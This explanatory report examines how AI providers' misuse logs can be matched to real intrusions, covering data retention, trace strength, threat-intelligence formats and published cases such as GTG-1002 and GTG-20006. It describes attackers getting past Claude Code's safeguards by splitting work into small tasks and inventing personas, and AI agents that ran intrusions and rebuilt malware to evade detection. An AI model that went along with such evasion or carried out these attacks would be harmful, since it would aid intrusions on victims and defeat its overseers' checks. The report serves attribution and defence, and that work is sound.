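# Linking AI providers' misuse records to real cyberattacks

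## What do AI providers see, and what does it mean to attribute an attack?

Linking AI misuse records to cyberattacks means comparing AI providers' records with the traces that intruders leave on the computers they break into. A provider is a company that runs an AI model and sells or gives access to it. It can often read what an attacker asked for, but it rarely learns what happened to the victim. The victim's investigators can usually reconstruct much of the break-in, though they seldom learn which model, account or person was behind it. A match is an analyst's judgement that a provider's record and an intrusion record belong to the same operation. Attribution is the broader term for a reasoned judgement, with a stated confidence, about who or what was behind an attack.

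An invented case shows how seeing an attack differs from attributing it. On 3 March someone opens an account with a provider, pays with a prepaid card and connects through a commercial VPN. Over four evenings the user has a coding agent (a model that runs commands as well as writing text) write and run a script that tries stolen passwords on a remote-login page. One password works. The agent lists the machines behind the page, and their names include a freight company's name. The provider's logs contain the instructions, the script, the commands and their results. The provider cannot tell from them whether the freight company had hired the user to test its defences, or what the user did by hand after closing the session.

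The freight company notices the breach on 20 April, when its files turn up for sale. Its logs record a login at two in the morning from a rented server, a new administrator account and a very large upload. A technician finds the script in a temporary folder but can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. The company and the AI provider now both have the script, the server's address and the times, but neither knows that the other has them. The provider may also have deleted the conversations by 20 April.

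### The records a provider holds

Misuse telemetry means provider records that can show abuse. The richest part is content: prompts, the model's outputs, uploaded files, and tool calls, which are the commands and searches a model issues when working as an agent. Tool calls matter because they record actions as well as requests, and they are now routine. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and found that 80% had misused Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

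Besides the content, providers hold account details, payment records, network addresses and usage statistics. These records reveal little about intent, but they often help identify a person. Providers also have alerts from classifiers, automated systems that score traffic for signs of harm. Each score is itself a record and can remain after the text it refers to has been deleted.

### From alert to ban

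Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Leads come from the company's detection tools and enforcement staff, and from intelligence partners and public sources, so a case can begin with a tip about an attack that no classifier caught.

An alert allows people to review the flagged activity. For the data it retains on its strongest models, Anthropic bars its staff from reading conversations by default, but a flag can give a small group of approved reviewers controlled access, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and whether other accounts belong to the same person. OpenAI (2025), for example, concluded that a single Russian-language operator was running several ChatGPT accounts through proxies and short-lived hosting. Anthropic attributes activity only when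 the evidence supports it. It bans the accounts either way, uses the findings to improve its safeguards, and shares what it has learned "when relevant".

Anthropic published the best-known case about two months after detecting it. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and labelled the actor GTG-1002. In November it announced with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tried to infiltrate about 30 targets (Fortune, 2025).

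A ban is much weaker evidence than that. It records a breach of the provider's usage policy, which can include writing malware that never reaches a victim. Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts because investigators had enough detail to describe what the users did, so the accounts don't represent everyone Anthropic banned. Cloud companies may also start with a milder response than a ban. Google's staff may first ask the customer to explain flagged prompts, and suspend access if the behaviour continues or is severe.

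### How long the records last

The main policies for business customers, as posted in late 2026, are from OpenAI, Anthropic (*How long do you store my organization's data?*), AWS (*Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*), Google and Microsoft. AWS, Google and Microsoft are especially important because they also resell other developers' models through their clouds.

| Route to the model | Prompts and outputs in storage for abuse monitoring | Holder |
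|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days by default | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's API | Up to 30 days; if flagged, up to 2 years, and classifier scores up to 7 | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock | All traffic, up to 30 days | AWS |
| OpenAI's closed models on Amazon Bedrock | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | AWS |
| Most Google models on Google Cloud | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Google |
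| Claude Fable and Mythos, and OpenAI's main GPT models, on Google Cloud | All traffic, up to 30 days | Google |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft Foundry | A sample after signs of abuse; no period given | Microsoft |

These are mostly upper limits. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not keep conversation content by default for most Claude models. Google's wording for its ordinary models suggests that logging may start only after a classifier flags suspicious activity, in which case the start of an attack could be missing from the records. Google also exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement from this logging by default. Users on consumer plans have some control over what is kept. In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic promises to remove deleted chats from back-end storage within 30 days.

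If a classifier flagged the sessions in March, a provider with Anthropic's policy could still have them two years later. Otherwise, the freight company's call on 20 April comes about two weeks too late, and only account and payment records are likely to remain.

Some business customers sign zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store prompts or outputs once it has answered a request. Even under these contracts, Anthropic keeps the classifier results and may hold flagged sessions for up to two years. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a particular customer, for particular models, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

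Anthropic stopped offering zero retention as a standard option on its strongest models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that an espionage or extortion campaign may only become visible when classifiers can compare many requests, which requires the company to keep them. Regulated firms objected. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* sets out a compromise in which the monitoring data can be stored in the customer's own cloud account and alerts go to the customer's staff, so nobody at Anthropic needs to read the text. In the meantime, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can have zero retention on the Fable models for a limited time. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system, in which the company learns the category and severity of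 an alert but sees no customer content unless the customer chooses to share it.

Zero retention deprives investigators of some evidence, though probably less than it first appears. It requires the provider's approval, so a criminal with a new account and a prepaid card will not have it. But an attacker may use a stolen API key, the secret string that lets software use a model and bills the use to an account. If the key belongs to a customer approved for zero retention, that customer may have the only copy of the conversation, or there may be no copy.

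Cloud resale also splits the evidence between companies, so an investigator who asks a model's developer for logs may be asking the wrong company. Microsoft does not make prompts available to OpenAI. AWS at first required customers to share their Claude Fable 5 data with the model's developer, but changed this during 2026. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS staff now review the data, and sharing with developers is "not supported today". For Google Cloud, Google's and Anthropic's pages conflict. Google tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Claude Fable 5, while Anthropic says the retained data stays inside Google's environment.

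### What incident responders collect

Incident responders, the specialists who investigate break-ins, gather login and network logs, copies of disks and memory, and any malware or scripts left behind on the systems the intruder touched. Occasionally they also get into the attacker's own server, which can reveal far more. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on sources of evidence about AI-enabled attacks, describes a case in which the firm Gambit Security recovered the attacker's standing instructions to Claude Code. But most of this material stays with the victim and its contractors. The essay cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement.

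Responders and security firms turn such material into threat intelligence, meaning organised knowledge about attackers. Its smallest unit is the indicator of compromise, a concrete trace such as the rented server's IP address, a domain, an email address or a file hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file). Indicators are precise and computers can compare them in bulk, but they become outdated. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage actor whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. A hash of the old version would not match the new one.

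A technique is a way of carrying out one step of an attack. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, gives each technique a standard name and number. For example, T1021.004 is remote access over SSH, a common protocol for controlling another machine. Techniques tend to outlast indicators because attackers can replace a server more easily than they can change how they work. But many attackers share the same techniques. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues mapped to ATT&CK, 574 had used the model to develop attack capabilities (T1587), so finding that technique in two records is almost no evidence that one person was behind both.

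In the same data, about 560 of the accounts had used the model to develop malware, and only 54 had used it for lateral movement, which is the spread from one compromised machine to others. Victims can detect lateral movement, but they can't see attackers writing malware on their own machines. If Anthropic's selection of accounts is at all typical, much of what providers record happens before anything appears in the victim's logs, which limits how much the two sets of records overlap.

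Analysts group accounts or intrusions that they judge to be one actor's work into an activity cluster, though the people behind it may never be named. Each organisation builds clusters from its own data and labels them its own way. An overlap between two organisations' clusters does not establish that they are the same actor. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a set of banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity track as UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388, respectively.

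Analysts often build clusters with the Diamond Model, which Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz set out in 2013. It describes every intrusion event as an adversary using a capability over some infrastructure against a victim. An analyst who knows one of these four corners uses it to look for the others, which is called pivoting. In the freight case, the responders can fill in the victim, the capability (the script) and the infrastructure (the rented server), but not the adversary. The provider also has the script and the server's address, plus an account closely tied to the adversary. An AI account doesn't fit neatly into one corner, because the attacker rents it like a server but also fills it with their own instructions.

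### Four questions in one word

Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued in "Attributing Cyber Attacks" (2015) that attribution is a matter of degree, and that the everyday sense of the word, naming the culprit, is misleading. They described analysts reducing uncertainty at three levels: tactical (how the attack worked), operational (what the attack amounted to as a whole, and what sort of attacker it suggests) and strategic (who was responsible, and why). How far analysts get depends on their skill, the time they have and the political stakes.

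When a model is involved, it helps to ask four separate questions, since each needs different evidence and different people want the answer.

**Was AI used at all?** Responders can sometimes tell from the malware, or from a pace that no human could keep up, but attackers can hide or fake these signs. Provider logs are much better evidence when they exist, but there are none if the attacker ran an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how it is used. This question matters most to policymakers, who need to know the answer across many incidents and roughly how much the model helped. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* gives the example that a government could require extra safeguards for a model if forensics and API monitoring showed that it had substantially helped many attacks.

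Identifying which provider and account an attacker used requires a trace that both the provider and the victim hold, such as a script or a server address. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different stages of their work, so there may be more than one right answer. Providers want to know so that they can ban the right accounts and find out what their classifiers missed. Victims want to know because the attacker's sessions might show which passwords the attacker took and which machines still need cleaning, though the law limits what a provider may tell them.

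To charge someone, police need to identify the person who operated the account. The registered holder may be another victim. Payments, language, reused nicknames and careless remarks can help identify the operator, sometimes in detail. In one espionage case, Anthropic identified two operators as undergraduates at a university in China's Hunan province, and knew that one of them was interviewing for an offensive cyber job at a security company.

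**Which sponsor?** Even that much detail did not show who, if anyone, had ordered the work. Anthropic noted that some of what the group collected matched state intelligence priorities, but it named no sponsoring agency. Governments want to know the sponsor before they impose sanctions or accuse another state, and most of the evidence lies outside both sets of logs, in who chose the targets, who paid and who received the stolen data. The sophistication of an attack has also become a much weaker clue. CyberScoop recounts that investigators long took sophisticated operations as a sign of state sponsorship and crude ones as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals. But in one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a lone hacktivist with stolen API keys sustained a campaign against several victims that, in the company's view, would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

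## What evidence can tie a provider account to an intrusion?

Either the provider or an incident responder can start the match. A provider that has banned an account can search outside reports for traces it found in the account's activity. A responder who finds a trace in an intrusion can ask a provider whether its logs contain it.

### Starting from the account

Investigators at the provider first collect details specific enough to search for, such as email addresses, domains, server addresses, malware names and unusual pieces of code. They search for these in published threat reports, data from security firms and their own past cases. If they find a match, they check the account for other evidence that should be there if the report describes the same operation.

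Overlaps between an account and an intrusion can differ greatly in strength. In 2025, OpenAI found that the email address behind at least one of the ChatGPT accounts resembling UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388 had reportedly also sent phishing messages. Details of the users' code resembled malware that Volexity calls GOVERSHELL and Proofpoint calls HealthKick. The users also wrote in Chinese and targeted Taiwan's semiconductor sector, which would fit more than one espionage group.

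A provider working this way can only recognise attackers whom somebody has already described. It also has to distinguish them from security researchers, who start asking models about malware once it is public and so may have the published code and domains in their accounts too. A trace that was in the account before the report came out is therefore much stronger evidence than one that appeared afterwards.

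### Starting from the intrusion

In late February 2026, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of an attacker's materials from a compromise of several Mexican government organisations. Dragos, an industrial security firm that helped with the investigation, reports in *AI in the Breach* that the materials contained substantial evidence that the attacker had used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the intrusions. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts involved.

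When an investigation starts from a known intrusion, the harm is already certain, and the attacker can be someone nobody has written about. But the responder may not know which provider to ask, because a script doesn't usually name the model that wrote it. They may have to put the same question to several providers, and each needs to have kept its logs. A provider also has to check who is asking, because an attacker could send the same question to find out whether the provider had noticed them.

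### Which traces are strong?

A trace is strong evidence if two unrelated records would hardly ever share it. The number of records also matters, because analysts who compare enough pairs will find even rare coincidences. The types of evidence below are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, but a particular trace can be stronger evidence than one of a type listed above it.

The first kind of evidence is an API key embedded in malware. The provider issued that exact string to one account and can look it up, and the string is too long and random to match by accident. Researchers have found such keys in real malware. But the account may belong to another victim. Anthropic describes a hacktivist whose tool rotated among stolen keys, so that the attack traffic blended in with the owners' traffic. The provider then still has to work out which of the account's requests came from the attacker.

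A registration email that also appears in an attack is nearly as good, because each address is unique and providers commonly make new users confirm that they can read mail sent to it. It is weaker evidence because attackers can forge a sender's address, and they send phishing from mailboxes they have broken into. The real owner of a hijacked mailbox may have a ChatGPT account unrelated to the attack.

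Domains and servers the attacker controls come next. A domain has one registrant at a time, and few people have reason to mention an obscure domain before it appears in a report. One criminal in Anthropic's 2026 cases registered a domain that imitated the French national police. A conversation about setting up that domain would be hard to explain innocently if it took place before anyone had published the domain.

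IP addresses are weaker evidence than domains because they can change hands or be shared. When a customer gives up a rented server, the hosting company can reassign its address, and VPNs and proxies let many people use one address at once. The Russian espionage actor in Anthropic's report staged malware on disposable servers, so an address from that operation could soon belong to a stranger. Analysts therefore need a time from both records as well as the address. The evidence is much stronger if attackers reach the model from the same machine they attack from. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, studied intruders in Latin America who ran NextChat, an open-source chat interface for AI models, on their own operational servers. If those servers sent the requests to the model, the provider and the victims could both have logged the same address.

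Victim names, internal hostnames and stolen data differ in how strongly they tie an account to an intrusion. Anyone may mention a company's name, but outsiders rarely know its internal hostnames, so hostnames are much stronger evidence. However, the company's administrators may paste hostnames into a chatbot every day, and responders may do so after a breach if they use a model to read the logs. Stolen data becomes weaker evidence once it is for sale, because the buyers have it as well. Victim details are still especially useful to a provider because the provider can use them to work out whom to warn.

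Code that appears both in a model's output and on a victim's machine is stronger evidence the longer and more distinctive it is. A long identical file is hard to explain away unless it came from a public repository or the attacker passed it on. Editing a file changes its hash, but analysts can still compare features that tend to survive editing, such as odd variable names, misspelt comments and fixed encryption keys. OpenAI noticed that the users in its 2025 case discussed the finer points of encryption but still put a simple static key in their code. A long random key found in both a conversation and a piece of malware would be close to proof of a link, but a key like "12345678" would be very weak evidence. Short, ordinary code is also weak evidence, because different people who ask a model for the same thing may get much the same answer.

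Timing is weak evidence by itself, because a large provider has many active accounts at any moment. A matching sequence of commands is much stronger evidence. If an agent issued forty commands and the victim's machine ran the same forty at the same intervals, chance would not be a credible explanation. Timing is also the best way to rule out a match. If the script was on the victim's machine a week before the account's user first requested it, the account was not the source.

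Shared techniques are weak evidence because so many attackers use the same ones. Even a long list of them is of limited help, because the median account that Guru and colleagues studied had used 16. Rare techniques narrow the field more. Fewer than 12 of the actors had used the model for remote services such as SSH, but even a match on that technique points to a type of attacker rather than a particular one.

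Language and working hours are the weakest evidence, because millions of people share them and an attacker can fake both, now using a model to fake the language. Anthropic's 2026 cases include a French-speaking criminal who searched Android apps for exposed credentials and a French-speaking hacktivist who searched public software containers for exposed API keys. Both worked with stolen AI keys. An analyst who relied on language and technique might well have treated them as one actor, but Anthropic tracks them separately, and their tools and aims were quite different.

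Several modest traces can add up to a strong case if they are independent, but often they aren't. For example, a domain, the IP address it points to and the security certificate on that server all come from one machine, so they aren't three independent pieces of evidence.

### The freight company's five traces

Suppose the provider in the invented freight case had flagged the March sessions, so the logs still exist, and the law allows the provider and the company's responders to compare their evidence. They find five things that appear in both sets of evidence.

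| Trace | What the check finds | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The script in the temporary folder | The hashes differ because someone changed one line. The other 211 lines match the model's output, including a misspelt comment, and no public repository has the script. | Strong |
| Internal machine names | The agent listed 31 names, and all of them are in the company's private inventory. The company had hired no testers. The account had the names six weeks before anyone noticed the breach, so it isn't a responder's. | Strong |
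| The rented server's address | The agent ran the script from this server on the night of the login. | Fairly strong |
| The time of the login | The provider's clock runs on UTC and the company's is two hours ahead. After correction, the two logs put the login two seconds apart. | Strong, but not independent of the address |
| A VPN address | The user reached the provider through it in March. The company logged a failed login from it on 12 April. | None |

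The VPN address is weak evidence because many customers share it and the two uses were five weeks apart, although it is the only one of the five that seems to help identify the person responsible. The company then finds that the failed login came from an employee on holiday who subscribes to the same VPN service and had mistyped a password, so the analysts discard the address.

The server's address and the time come from the same login entry, so they count for little more than one trace. The script, the machine names and that login would be very hard to explain if the account had nothing to do with the break-in.

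The analysts can now say with high confidence that someone used this account to break into the freight company and list its machines. They can have only moderate confidence that the same person stole the files, because the provider has no record of the upload and criminals who get into a network may sell that access to others. The analysts make no judgement about who the person is, because they can't identify anyone from a prepaid card and a VPN. If the script had been the only evidence linking the account to the intrusion, their confidence in the first judgement would drop to moderate, since the attacker could have got the script from somebody else.

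### How analysts write a match down

Analysts often share findings in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard machine-readable format. It represents an operation as a set of objects, such as an indicator, a piece of malware, a campaign or a threat actor. Separate relationship objects record how these connect, for example that a campaign "uses" a certain tool. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) is the companion standard for delivery. A TAXII server holds collections of STIX objects, and subscribers' systems fetch new ones over an encrypted web connection.

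In the freight case, analysts would record the server's address as an indicator with a start date and an expiry date, which is how STIX handles stale addresses. They would record the script as a file object with its hash, the provider's account as a user-account object, and the match as a relationship between the account and the intrusion. They can give that relationship its own confidence score from 0 to 100, and on one of the standard's scales "high" starts at 70. A separate score is useful because they may be sure of the address and the script but much less sure that the two records belong together.

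The format is less suited to recording what only the provider saw. STIX 2.1, the current version, has no ready-made object for a prompt, a conversation or an AI model's part in an attack. Organisations can define their own extensions, but a recipient's software can use them only if it has been set up to do so. Much of this information is likely to end up as free text in a description field, where people can read it but computers can't easily compare it.

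Analysts can add ATT&CK numbers to the steps of the attack. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) refers to a STIX version of ATT&CK, so a finding can link directly to the catalogue's entry for a technique.

### What ATT&CK lacks for AI-run attacks

Guru and colleagues could map all 13,873 actions they observed to version 18 of ATT&CK. But they reported in June 2026 that ATT&CK had no identifier for the behaviour that set the most dangerous actors apart, which was using an AI system that runs a whole attack without human intervention and decides in real time where to go next. GTG-1002 got the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale, yet its 30 techniques looked much like those of dozens of medium-risk actors. ATT&CK catalogues the individual steps of an attack, so it has no natural place for orchestration, the way an agent chains those steps together.

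In the catalogue's entry for the GTG-1002 campaign, for example, MITRE lists familiar techniques, such as vulnerability scanning and the use of valid accounts, and explains in prose how the attackers used Claude Code for each. One technique number, T1588.007, records that they obtained access to AI, but not how much of the work the AI did. In the machine-readable version, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, each technique number has its own field, while Claude Code's role appears in a comment. Software that sorts campaigns by technique number could barely distinguish this campaign from one that people ran by hand.

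MITRE has added AI techniques since version 18, but they only partly address Anthropic's point. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates version 19 to 28 April 2026, shortly before Anthropic published its study. That version added T1682, which covers attackers who use public AI services to research their targets. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) warns that much of this activity happens outside the target's view. A provider may have a full record of it while the victim has none, so T1682 will seldom appear in both sets of records. Another new technique, T1683, covers text, images and other media that attackers create, with or without AI. MITRE's *Generate Content* excludes malicious code, which stays under the existing technique for developing capabilities whether a person or a model wrote it.

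Version 20 of ATT&CK followed on 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month announces "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and a new campaign entry for the AI-assisted breach in Mexico. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* marks the new entries. In the first eight of the 15 tactics, the new techniques are two forms of prompt injection (feeding a model instructions that make it misbehave) and Anti-Automation Evasion. None of these marks an attack as run by an AI agent. Guru and colleagues had proposed new categories that apply across the whole framework, and said that Anthropic was discussing changes with MITRE. MITRE's summary of version 20 doesn't mention such categories.

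MITRE's other catalogue, ATLAS, doesn't fill the gap because it covers attacks on AI systems. For instance, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) has been building ATLAS test scenarios in which an attacker manipulates an organisation's chatbot.

Providers currently label misuse cases differently. OpenAI tagged its 2025 case with "LLM ATT&CK" categories such as "LLM-Assisted Post-Compromise Activity", while Anthropic sorts its cases by standard ATT&CK numbers and its own risk score. Anyone comparing the two companies' cases would have to translate between the two systems by hand.

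A standard identifier for orchestration would make it easier to count AI-run attacks, but it would probably help less in matching a provider account to an intrusion. Anthropic reports that freely available frameworks such as PentAGI already provide much of what GTG-1002 had to build. If most attackers come to use such frameworks, orchestration will be another technique they share, so it will do little to distinguish one attacker from another.

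## How have providers linked accounts to known attackers?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published cases in which they linked accounts on their own services to a known hacking group, or at least to a country. The companies chose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its 2026 cases as its most notable rather than typical, so the evidence behind an ordinary ban is probably thinner.

### OpenAI's October 2025 cases

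OpenAI published three cyber cases in October 2025. The most convincing concerns the Chinese-language accounts that resembled UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388. In its logs, the company saw users drafting phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, and writing and fixing malware. Each email was a short, polite message from a supposed academic, business contact or conference organiser. The users often asked for regional wording or a mention of a particular institution, yet they left implausible contact details in the signatures.

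OpenAI compared this activity with what Proofpoint and Volexity had published. The best evidence is an account's registration email address, which had reportedly also been used for phishing. OpenAI could see the address in its own records but relied on others for the phishing. It found this in "at least one case" and didn't publish its reasons for grouping the other accounts with that one. The address is good evidence about all the accounts if they shared a payment card or a machine, but only about the account registered with it if OpenAI grouped them just because they made similar requests.

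The overlap with GOVERSHELL and HealthKick is harder to weigh because OpenAI didn't say which details of the code matched, or whether the code was in the conversations before the security firms described the malware.

OpenAI said the activity "overlapped with public reporting" on the two groups and had hallmarks "consistent with cyber operations conducted to service PRC intelligence requirements". Those hallmarks were the Chinese language and the choice of targets, which included Taiwan's chip industry, American academics and think tanks, and ethnic and political groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. Such targets would suit a government hacker, a contractor, or a freelancer who hoped to sell the results, and OpenAI did not say who the users worked for.

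OpenAI also didn't show that any of the emails reached anyone, or that any of the code ran on a victim's machine. It couldn't tell whether the users acted on an idea for automating their phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The closest thing to outside support is a Volexity article from the same month, linked in OpenAI's report, about targeted attacks that used language models. If Volexity concluded from the intrusions alone that the attackers used language models, two companies with different evidence agree that the group used AI, though not that it used these accounts.

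OpenAI was more cautious about a cluster of Korean-language accounts. Indicators from its investigation overlapped with a report by the security firm Trellix on phishing against South Korean diplomatic missions. The attackers installed XenoRAT, a program for controlling someone else's computer, and used the code-sharing site GitHub to send commands to infected machines. Trellix linked the phishing campaign to North Korea. OpenAI agreed that the language, working hours and subject matter fitted what the security industry knows of North Korean hackers, but said it was "not able to independently make an attribution".

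The published evidence supports caution about linking these accounts to North Korea. The users wrote in Korean, as South Koreans also do, and were active at hours that fit the UTC+8 and UTC+9 time zones, which cover both Koreas, Japan and China. OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, so anyone there would have to connect through another country, and their network address would show that country instead. Many of the accounts were active during the same short periods, each on its own task, such as converting Chrome extensions for Safari or setting up VPN servers. That looks like a team dividing up its work, but an ordinary software team might show the same pattern.

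OpenAI also found no evidence that its models had generated the malicious files in the campaigns Trellix reported. It left open the possibility that the same people used ChatGPT for other parts of the campaigns.

In the third case, OpenAI linked the Russian-language malware developer's accounts to criminal groups because it saw the users post evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel dedicated to those groups. But criminals exaggerate, and OpenAI couldn't verify anything that happened off its platform. The posts also don't link the accounts to any particular victim.

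A provider can also match its accounts to another provider's. In the same report, OpenAI credited Anthropic's "timely and detailed reporting" with helping it recognise an actor behind an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed in 2025. OpenAI had already disrupted the same actor in 2024.

### GTG-1002 and its critics

Critics said that such detail was missing from Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002, the campaign that Anthropic attributed to "a Chinese state-sponsored group".

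Anthropic had an unusually direct view of this campaign. According to MITRE, the operators had Claude Code scan networks, test stolen credentials, query internal databases and create a hidden account for getting back in later. They got past the model's safeguards by splitting the attack into small tasks and inventing personas. When an agent runs the commands itself, the provider's log is also a log of the intrusion, so Anthropic needed much less outside help than OpenAI to connect its accounts to attacks. Anthropic also said with high confidence who ordered the commands, although a log of commands doesn't usually show that.

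Outsiders had little evidence to judge the claim by. Security researchers complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, no malware hashes, no code and no list of victims, and some thought it read more like marketing than forensics. Without a server address or a hash, organisations couldn't search their logs for the same attacker, and security firms couldn't check whether GTG-1002 was a group they already tracked under another name.

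None of this shows that Anthropic was wrong. A provider may hold back details to protect victims or to avoid telling attackers how it found them. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic shares technical indicators with partners in government and industry, so those partners may have been able to check more of the attribution than the public, which has to take it on trust.

Later publications added detail but no independent confirmation. In June 2026, Guru and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, reported that the group ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing tools, and connected such tools to the model. They also wrote that the group had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, but didn't name them. MITRE's catalogue entry describes the roughly 30 targets only by sector: technology, finance, chemicals and government.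 MITRE compiles the catalogue from published reports, so the entry isn't based on a separate investigation.

Descriptions of GTG-1002 have also become more cautious. MITRE calls it a "likely China nexus" actor, meaning that it probably has a connection to China but doesn't necessarily act on government orders. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic itself referred to "a suspected state-sponsored campaign" without explaining the change. The report's introduction uses "suspected" for state-sponsored groups in general, so the company may only have adopted more careful wording for all such groups.

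### GTG-20006 and the hotel Wi-Fi attacks

Anthropic gave outsiders much more usable information in its September 2026 report, especially on GTG-20006, the Russian espionage actor whose agents rebuilt detected malware. The company saw the actor use AI at every stage, from scanning email servers to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It counted more than 20 target organisations. The main targets were Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats, followed by companies in the drone supply chain. The actor stole the complete software development kit for one drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. One operator was a Russian speaker who used the handle "JackPoterz".

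Other companies had already found part of this campaign from the victims' side. According to Anthropic, the actor compromised at least three vendors that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It then changed their DNS records, which match web addresses to servers, to send guests' traffic to servers it controlled. Those servers offered guests malware through ClickFix, a trick in which a web page persuades people to run a malicious command by presenting it as a fix for a problem.

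The security firm ReliaQuest reported attacks of this kind on 23 July 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), the gateway behind the Wi-Fi login page also handled DNS on the networks ReliaQuest investigated, so whoever controlled the gateway could redirect guests. Four days later, Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, passed on a warning, *Attack via Hotel Wi-Fi Targets Microsoft 365 Account Credentials* (2026), which lists sightings in several US cities, India and Saudi Arabia.

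Microsoft (2026) published a much fuller account on 31 July. It named the campaign CaptiveCrunch, after the "captive portals" that users see when they join guest Wi-Fi, and attributed it to a group it tracks as Storm-2945. It assessed that Storm-2945 is a sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

The two companies' descriptions overlap in several places:

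| | Anthropic, on GTG-20006 | Microsoft, on Storm-2945 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel Wi-Fi | Changed DNS records at Wi-Fi vendors | Manipulated DNS and web traffic on guest networks |
| Lures | ClickFix pages and fake updates, with malware for Windows, Android and iOS | ClickFix pages and fake updates, with malware for Windows and signs of an Android version |
| Microsoft 365 accounts | Tricked users into approving the attacker's login, then registered its own devices with the victim's organisation | The same |
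| Windows malware | Includes a program called CloudSyncSvc | Includes CornFlake, which installs itself as "Cloud Sync Service" |
| Security updates | Malware stops the victim's machine from receiving them | The password stealer ChocoShell locks Microsoft Defender's updates |

Other attackers also use fake updates and login tricks, so those overlaps are weak evidence by themselves. The details of the Windows malware are more distinctive, although attackers like dull names such as "Cloud Sync" because they blend in. The combination makes coincidence unlikely, since it would be odd for two unrelated Russian espionage groups to attack hotel Wi-Fi in the same months with such similar software.

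Anthropic's wording was still guarded. It wrote that its attribution was "consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard", and gave no level of confidence. It is unclear from this sentence how much of the attribution Anthropic worked out itself and how much it took from others. The company mentioned Microsoft's post as a report on "the method of theft and malware delivery used here", without quite saying that the two companies had described the same operation.

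The companies had been in contact. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI in its post for their "collaboration and support during this investigation", without saying what either contributed. This contact makes the match more credible, because the companies may have compared details that neither published. But it also means that Microsoft and Anthropic's agreement about Midnight Blizzard isn't two independent findings. Anthropic may have relied on Microsoft for the name, and Microsoft may have relied on the AI companies for part of its finding that Storm-2945 used AI in much of its work.

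Linking these accounts to the Russian state therefore depends on three claims, any of which could be wrong: Anthropic's users are Storm-2945, Storm-2945 belongs to Midnight Blizzard, and Midnight Blizzard works for the SVR. The two governments' statements cover only the last claim. For the second, Microsoft cited technical similarities to Storm-2372, another sub-cluster of Midnight Blizzard that ran the same kind of login phishing in 2025. It also cited similar victims, a similar way of extracting email from Microsoft 365, and the use of messaging apps to approach targets. Other groups can share all of these methods and targets.

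Some analysts have linked hotel Wi-Fi attacks to a different Russian agency. CPO Magazine reports that ReliaQuest had described a similar campaign linked to APT28, a group associated with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence. Microsoft acknowledged some similarities between CaptiveCrunch and a DNS hijacking operation that it had attributed in April 2026 to the same group, which it calls Forest Blizzard. It still attributed CaptiveCrunch to Storm-2945. Neither company doubted that the attackers were Russian, so the evidence for the country is better than the evidence for the agency.

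A third company, ReversingLabs, which analyses malicious files, says it had identified and classified the malware weeks before Anthropic published its report. In 25 days it received five builds of a stager, a small program that prepares the way for the main malware, each with a different hash. It sorted them into two variants using fuzzy hashing, which measures how similar files are. That fits Anthropic's account of agents that rebuild malware whenever a scanner flags it, but ReversingLabs says its data can't show whether AI did the rebuilding. The firm sells malware analysis, so it had a commercial reason to say it found the malware first. Still, its files are evidence that the malware existed outside Anthropic's logs.

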